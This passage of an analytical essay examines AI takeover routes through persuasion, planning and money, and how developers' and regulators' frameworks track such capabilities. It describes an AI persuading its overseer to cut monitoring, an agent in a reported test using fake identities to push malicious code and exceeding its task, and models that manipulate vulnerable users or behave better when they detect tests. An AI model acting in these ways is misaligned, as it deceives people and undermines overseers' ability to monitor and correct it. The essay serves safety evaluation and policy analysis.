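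However, the AI might not have to convert anything. MIRI quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that machines that are better at programming could build machines that are better still, and that other reasoning abilities would plausibly improve too. MIRI leaves open whether those other abilities would keep up or "lag far behind". If persuasion and programming both depend on a general ability, an AI that improves at programming could become more persuasive as a side effect. If they are separate, it would have to work on persuasion deliberately. So if the abilities are inseparable, the case that an AI has many independent routes to power is weaker, but the case that improving one ability could improve the others is stronger.

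### A small advantage in the right position

Some people argue that an AI could take over without a superpower, because slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough for an AI in the right position. Suppose an AI advises the head of the company that developed it and is only a little more persuasive than her best human adviser. If it convinces her that it is safe, she could monitor it less, give it more computing power and deploy it to millions of users.

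Sotala describes an AI that officially only gives advice but is effectively in control, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Such an AI would hardly need to be persuasive. He also points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal.

The best reply is that powerful people are already surrounded by others who want to influence them. The head of the company has a board, rivals and employees, and some of them would object if she began handing control to an AI. They may also use AI advisers of their own. People also adapt to new forms of manipulation, unlike a computer with an unpatched security flaw. Carlsmith stresses that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the AI's ability. He cites Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities"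 and "superpowers", by which an AI can be extraordinarily capable without having power over equally capable rivals.

An AI could try to get around this by backing many people at once. If it supports 100 ambitious politicians and each has an independent 1% chance of taking over a country, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But because the same AI backs all of them, any one of them could expose the whole scheme. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that none of them does is only about 13%. Dictators have taken over countries with no more than human skill, but many more people with similar ambitions have failed.

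The claim is still plausible for an AI that already has unusual access and faces little scrutiny, but then most of the danger comes from the access and the lack of scrutiny. The same AI with the same persuasion score would be much less dangerous if it answered questions about parcel deliveries.

### Ability without planning

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will become superhuman at persuasion before they can plan in pursuit of their own objectives. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need for a task from how humans do it. The success of o3 with human targets suggests that persuasion could be another task where such predictions fail.

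An AI that doesn't plan could still cause a catastrophe, because a person could do the planning. The Stuxnet computer worm had no objectives, but it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site because its human operators had chosen the target and designed the attack. Similarly, a political movement or an intelligence agency could use a superhumanly persuasive AI to take over a country.

One reply is that this would be a takeover by people rather than by AI. The difference matters for prevention, because police and access controls can stop people from misusing an AI but don't change a misaligned AI's goals. A human planner can also direct only a limited number of systems at once, and has to send instructions that investigators might find. But everyone else could lose power just as permanently to a dictator with an AI as to the AI itself.

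A different reply is that AI systems with the other abilities will probably also be able to plan. Carlsmith gives three reasons and puts the most weight on the first. Planning is useful for most of what people want AI to do, such as running a business or winning an election. Training a system that plans may be the most efficient way to get one that can learn many tasks. And planning could emerge as a by-product of training a system to do something else well.

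Developments since 2021 support him. AI agents like Luna and the vending-machine models now pursue business goals over long periods, though often with poor plans. The people who deploy these agents set their goals, so this isn't evidence that the agents seek power, but it makes it risky to assume that a highly persuasive AI couldn't plan.

### Which forms of the argument survive

The overlaps leave the argument from general superintelligence almost unchanged. If abilities overlap heavily, the argument is somewhat stronger, because an AI that becomes excellent at one ability is more likely to become excellent at the others. It still faces Davis's objection that an AI could be better than people at everything and not be powerful enough to defeat them.

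Sotala is right that ruling out one takeover scenario doesn't rule out the rest, but having many possible routes raises the probability of takeover by less if the routes overlap. Hiring, bribery and propaganda, for example, aren't independent if they all depend on the same planning and secrecy.

Bostrom's claim that a single superpower could be enough is more convincing for intelligence amplification than for social manipulation. An AI that is superhuman at AI research could test its improvements quickly and build the abilities it lacks. An AI that is superhuman only at persuasion would have to get other people to supply money, plans and technical work, and it might not be able to tell whether the plans and technical work were good.

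The overlaps strengthen the case for worrying about combinations of moderate abilities. An AI could match a specialist's influence without having a superpower, through small improvements that each look harmless. This undermines attempts to judge what an AI could do by assessing its abilities one at a time. A low persuasion score is good evidence that an AI couldn't take over through persuasion alone. To conclude that it couldn't take over at all, assessors would also need to know how well it plans, how much money it controls and whom it can talk to.

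## Which abilities developers and regulators should track

Most developers assess abilities one at a time. They list a few that could do enormous harm and set a threshold for each. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. An ability with such a threshold is a tracked capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company frameworks that contain these lists were also a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the EU.

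### How five lists divide the abilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, three of which overlap with Bostrom's social manipulation. "Persuasion and manipulation" covers shaping people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. "Deception" covers inventing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect someone and keeping track of what to withhold. "Political strategy" combines social modelling with planning in situations with many actors. Planning appears twice in the list, because long-horizon planning also has its own entry.

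Three developers and one regulator have published more recent lists. The developers' lists are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The regulator's is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| List | Persuasion or manipulation | Deception | Planning | Money |
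|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry, and part of political strategy | Earning revenue, under "self-proliferation" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Dropped in April 2025 | Studied, no threshold | Studied, no threshold | Acquiring resources: studied, no threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Own threshold | Partly, under "stealth and situational awareness" | No entry | No entry |
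| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No threshold | "Subterfuge", as part of a broader threshold | "Goal-directed operation", as part of the same threshold | No entry |
| EU Code of Practice | One of four named risks | Part of the manipulation risk | A factor to consider in assessing risks | No entry |

All four official lists cover biological and chemical weapons, and all but Anthropic's have a category for cyberattacks. OpenAI also has "research categories" for abilities it studies without setting thresholds.

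Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings is unusual because it combines several conditions. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for subterfuge, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The first two conditions concern how the system is used rather than how skilled it is, so an AI could cross the threshold without any gain in skill if its developer gave it more access.

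None of the official lists has a threshold for hiring people, bribing them or becoming rich. Shevlane and colleagues come closest. Their entry on self-proliferation, an AI's ability to escape and spread, includes earning money to rent computers and "suborning an engineer", which means inducing one to do wrong, often with a bribe. Anthropic's policy once had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the goal that evaluators gave GPT-4 in the TaskRabbit experiment. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought the levels of these abilities it had first considered required its stronger safeguards.

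The same act can also fall under different headings. One survey classified fraud, election tampering and the grooming of terrorists as risks from deception. The later *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) moves many of these to "persuasion and manipulation" and focuses its deception threshold on models that deceive their evaluators. If one company used the survey's headings and another used the paper's, a romance scam would count toward deception risk at the first and persuasion risk at the second.

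### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The highest of its four levels described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Version 2 removed the category in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and look for misuse after release.

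Under version 2 of its risk framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk from it meets five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

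Persuasion does well on the first two criteria, since researchers have measured it many times. The others are harder to meet if we think of persuasion as propaganda. It would be very difficult to prove that a chatbot's arguments caused thousands of deaths, and governments ran propaganda campaigns long before AI. The harm may also be reversible. In the British experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared months later.

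Persuading a single person can have immediate and irreversible effects. If an AI talks an engineer into switching off its monitoring, her regret the next day doesn't undo the effects. Whether persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability therefore depends partly on whom the AI persuades. Evidence that changes in opinion fade is a fairly good reason not to treat mass propaganda as a catastrophic risk, but it says little about the risk of an AI persuading its overseers.

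Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

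Google DeepMind also described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups that talk to an AI, one with explicit steering and the other with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They record how well manipulation works (efficacy) separately from how often the model tries it (propensity). This improves on tests that measure only changes of opinion, because a model that manipulates skilfully when told to may never do so otherwise.

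Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so the threshold concerns what people could do with a model. It treats a model pursuing its own ends as a separate risk, misalignment, for which it tracks stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness includes a model knowing that it is an AI and being able to tell whether it is being tested. This division helps in choosing safeguards, since banning a malicious user does nothing about a misaligned model. But a model could use the same insight into people to help a propagandist or to falsely reassure its own overseer, so a high manipulation score should prompt a closer look at misalignment too.

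The EU's definition is broader and covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A trade minister would clearly count as a high-stakes decision-maker, but a customs official probably wouldn't. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it still has to consider manipulation when it assesses risks for the EU. In May 2026 it published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

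### The software maintainer who refused

An incident in July 2026 is a useful check on these lists. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

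In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent needed technical skill to write the code and social skill to get it approved. It also lied about who was asking. The next table shows where this combination of abilities would fit in each list. The placements are interpretations, since none of the lists includes the incident.

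| List | Closest category | What the category could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Cyber-offence, deception, and persuasion and manipulation | Little, but the list sets no thresholds |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity | The fake identities and the pressure, unless cyber tests include them |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber, and perhaps stealth and situational awareness | Pressure on one person, which is hardly a systematic change in beliefs |
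| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An attack on outsiders by an agent with no privileged access |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence and loss of control | Pressure on someone who may not be a high-stakes decision-maker |

A cyber threshold is the most likely to have covered the incident, but only because the incident involved code. The manipulation thresholds fit badly because their drafters were thinking mainly of mass influence or powerful targets. This poor fit matters most for OpenAI's list of thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. An equally deceptive agent that pressured an accountant instead of a programmer might not reach any of OpenAI's thresholds.

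The agent's attempt to deceive the maintainer was alarming because nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A persuasion test would have been falsely reassuring, because the attempt failed. Capability thresholds are poorly suited to detecting this tendency, since they measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. An agent that had persuaded the maintainer on the testers' instructions would have shown more skill but given less reason to suspect misalignment.

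We shouldn't infer too much about the agent's intentions either. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and how far it thought the situation was fictional. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But the fault doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

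AISI's security team discovered the incident by noticing unusual data leaving a test system, not from a test score. The maintainer had already judged the code for himself. Developers can use a list of tracked capabilities to decide when to add such defences, but the ones that worked in this case were ordinary monitoring and careful review.

### What separate thresholds do well

The main advantage of a separate threshold is that outsiders can hold a company to it. OpenAI published its Critical cybersecurity threshold before it had a model that came close. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model, Astra, met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards, and critics could check OpenAI's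 conduct against the standard it had already published.

Enforcement still depends on the company, which can rewrite its own rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to revise its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the threshold, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Safeguards this expensive give the company a reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold that triggers them.

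Separate thresholds also make comparison easier. If two developers give the same persuasion test to similar groups of people, a regulator can see which model changed more minds. Results from a combined test are harder to compare because the employees in one developer's simulated office may be easier to fool than those in another's.

Even when an ability is easy to measure, it can be hard to say how much of it is dangerous. Suppose a regulator sets a persuasion threshold at a 20-point shift in opinion. Nobody knows whether a model that reaches it is close to causing a catastrophe, or whether one that scores 19 is safe. The score also reflects a mixture of techniques, because models told to use one often add others, as they did in Smith and colleagues' experiment with AI overseers.

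A model's average effect on people can hide the most worrying cases. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes research in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving well with everyone else. If a model shifted the opinions of 2% of participants by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, its average effect would be 1 point, and testers who published only that average would make the model look almost harmless.

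Anthropic has struggled to apply a threshold even for AI research, which seems easier to measure than manipulation. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk instead of relying on those judgments alone. It has since clarified or revised the threshold's wording twice, and it acknowledges in the July version of its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

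### What combined tests add

One reason to test abilities together is that they amplify one another. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once. Grey and Segerie write that deception combined with strong planning could allow long-term manipulation, and that deception combined with situational awareness could let a model behave well only during tests.

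A combined test can measure this amplification directly. Suppose testers put the shipping company's AI in a simulated office and record how often it gets the accountant to approve an improper payment. In some runs the AI must send her a standard message, and in the others it writes its own. In half the runs of each kind, it can also offer her $5,000. The results below are invented.

| | Nothing to offer | $5,000 to offer |
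|---|---|---|
| Standard message | 5% | 20% |
| Writes its own messages | 15% | 60% |

Better messages alone raise the AI's success rate by 10 percentage points, and money alone raises it by 15. If the two effects simply added up, the AI would succeed 30% of the time with both. It succeeds 60% of the time, so half of its success comes from combining persuasion and money. Testers who measured the two separately would have missed the combined effect.

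In a test like this one, the estimate of the combined effect has twice the margin of error of the estimate for the average effect of either ability alone, so testers need four times as many runs to measure it as precisely. They also have to choose which combinations to test, because Shevlane and colleagues' nine capabilities form 36 pairs and 502 combinations of two or more.

The AISI runs show how hard it is to generalise from such tests. They were meant to measure cyber skill, but because the agents could act freely, the runs also revealed deception and attempted manipulation.

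| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks much more inclined to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them, so a few early decisions could have raised the count for Mythos 5. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

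Running the AISI test on the open internet made it informative but also exposed real people to the agents. A sealed simulation avoids this, but a model may recognise it and behave better than usual. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites research in which models recognised tests unprompted and behaved more safely in them, an effect that grew with model size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same possibility among the limitations of its own assessment. Models may recognise separate tests too, but a persuasion test with paid volunteers at least measures how real people react.

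A combined score can also be hard to interpret. In the vending-machine simulation, for example, one could infer little about a model's skill at deception from a high final balance.

Anthropic's recent policy relies less on scores of either kind. It calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems won't cause a catastrophe, rather than fixing a list of safeguards for each future level of ability. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its defences would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. With this approach, developers can consider an AI's skills, access and monitoring together. However, as Anthropic acknowledges, they may disagree about what makes an argument good enough.

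### What to track

It makes sense to use both separate thresholds and combined tests because they serve different purposes. Cyberattacks and weapons design should each have their own threshold because a very high level of either could be dangerous with little help from other abilities. Persuasion should have one too, provided the threshold covers influence over a single overseer as well as over the public. OpenAI's reasons for dropping the persuasion category apply mainly to propaganda.

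Planning contributes to nearly every route to an AI takeover, which is a strong reason to measure it. But setting a threshold for it is harder, because customers want AI agents that can plan, and a low threshold would cover almost every useful product. Developers could still publish planning scores and use them to interpret scores for other abilities.

It may be simplest to test all leading models on the same few scenarios that combine abilities, such as bribing an official or lying to an auditor, and to vary the details so that developers can't train for the test. Developers could reduce the cost by testing only models with moderately high scores on two or more abilities, which would still catch models whose combined abilities are missed by tests of each ability alone. However, new models tend to improve at many things together, so nearly every leading model would soon qualify.

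Money needs different treatment because it isn't an ability. A model doesn't acquire it in training, and whoever deploys the model decides what it can spend. Developers could record an agent's budget, its accounts and the people it can contact alongside its test scores, and reassess the risk when any of these changes. The shipping company could also require a second person to approve every payment to a new recipient, which would make it harder for the AI to bribe the customs official, however well it scored on persuasion.
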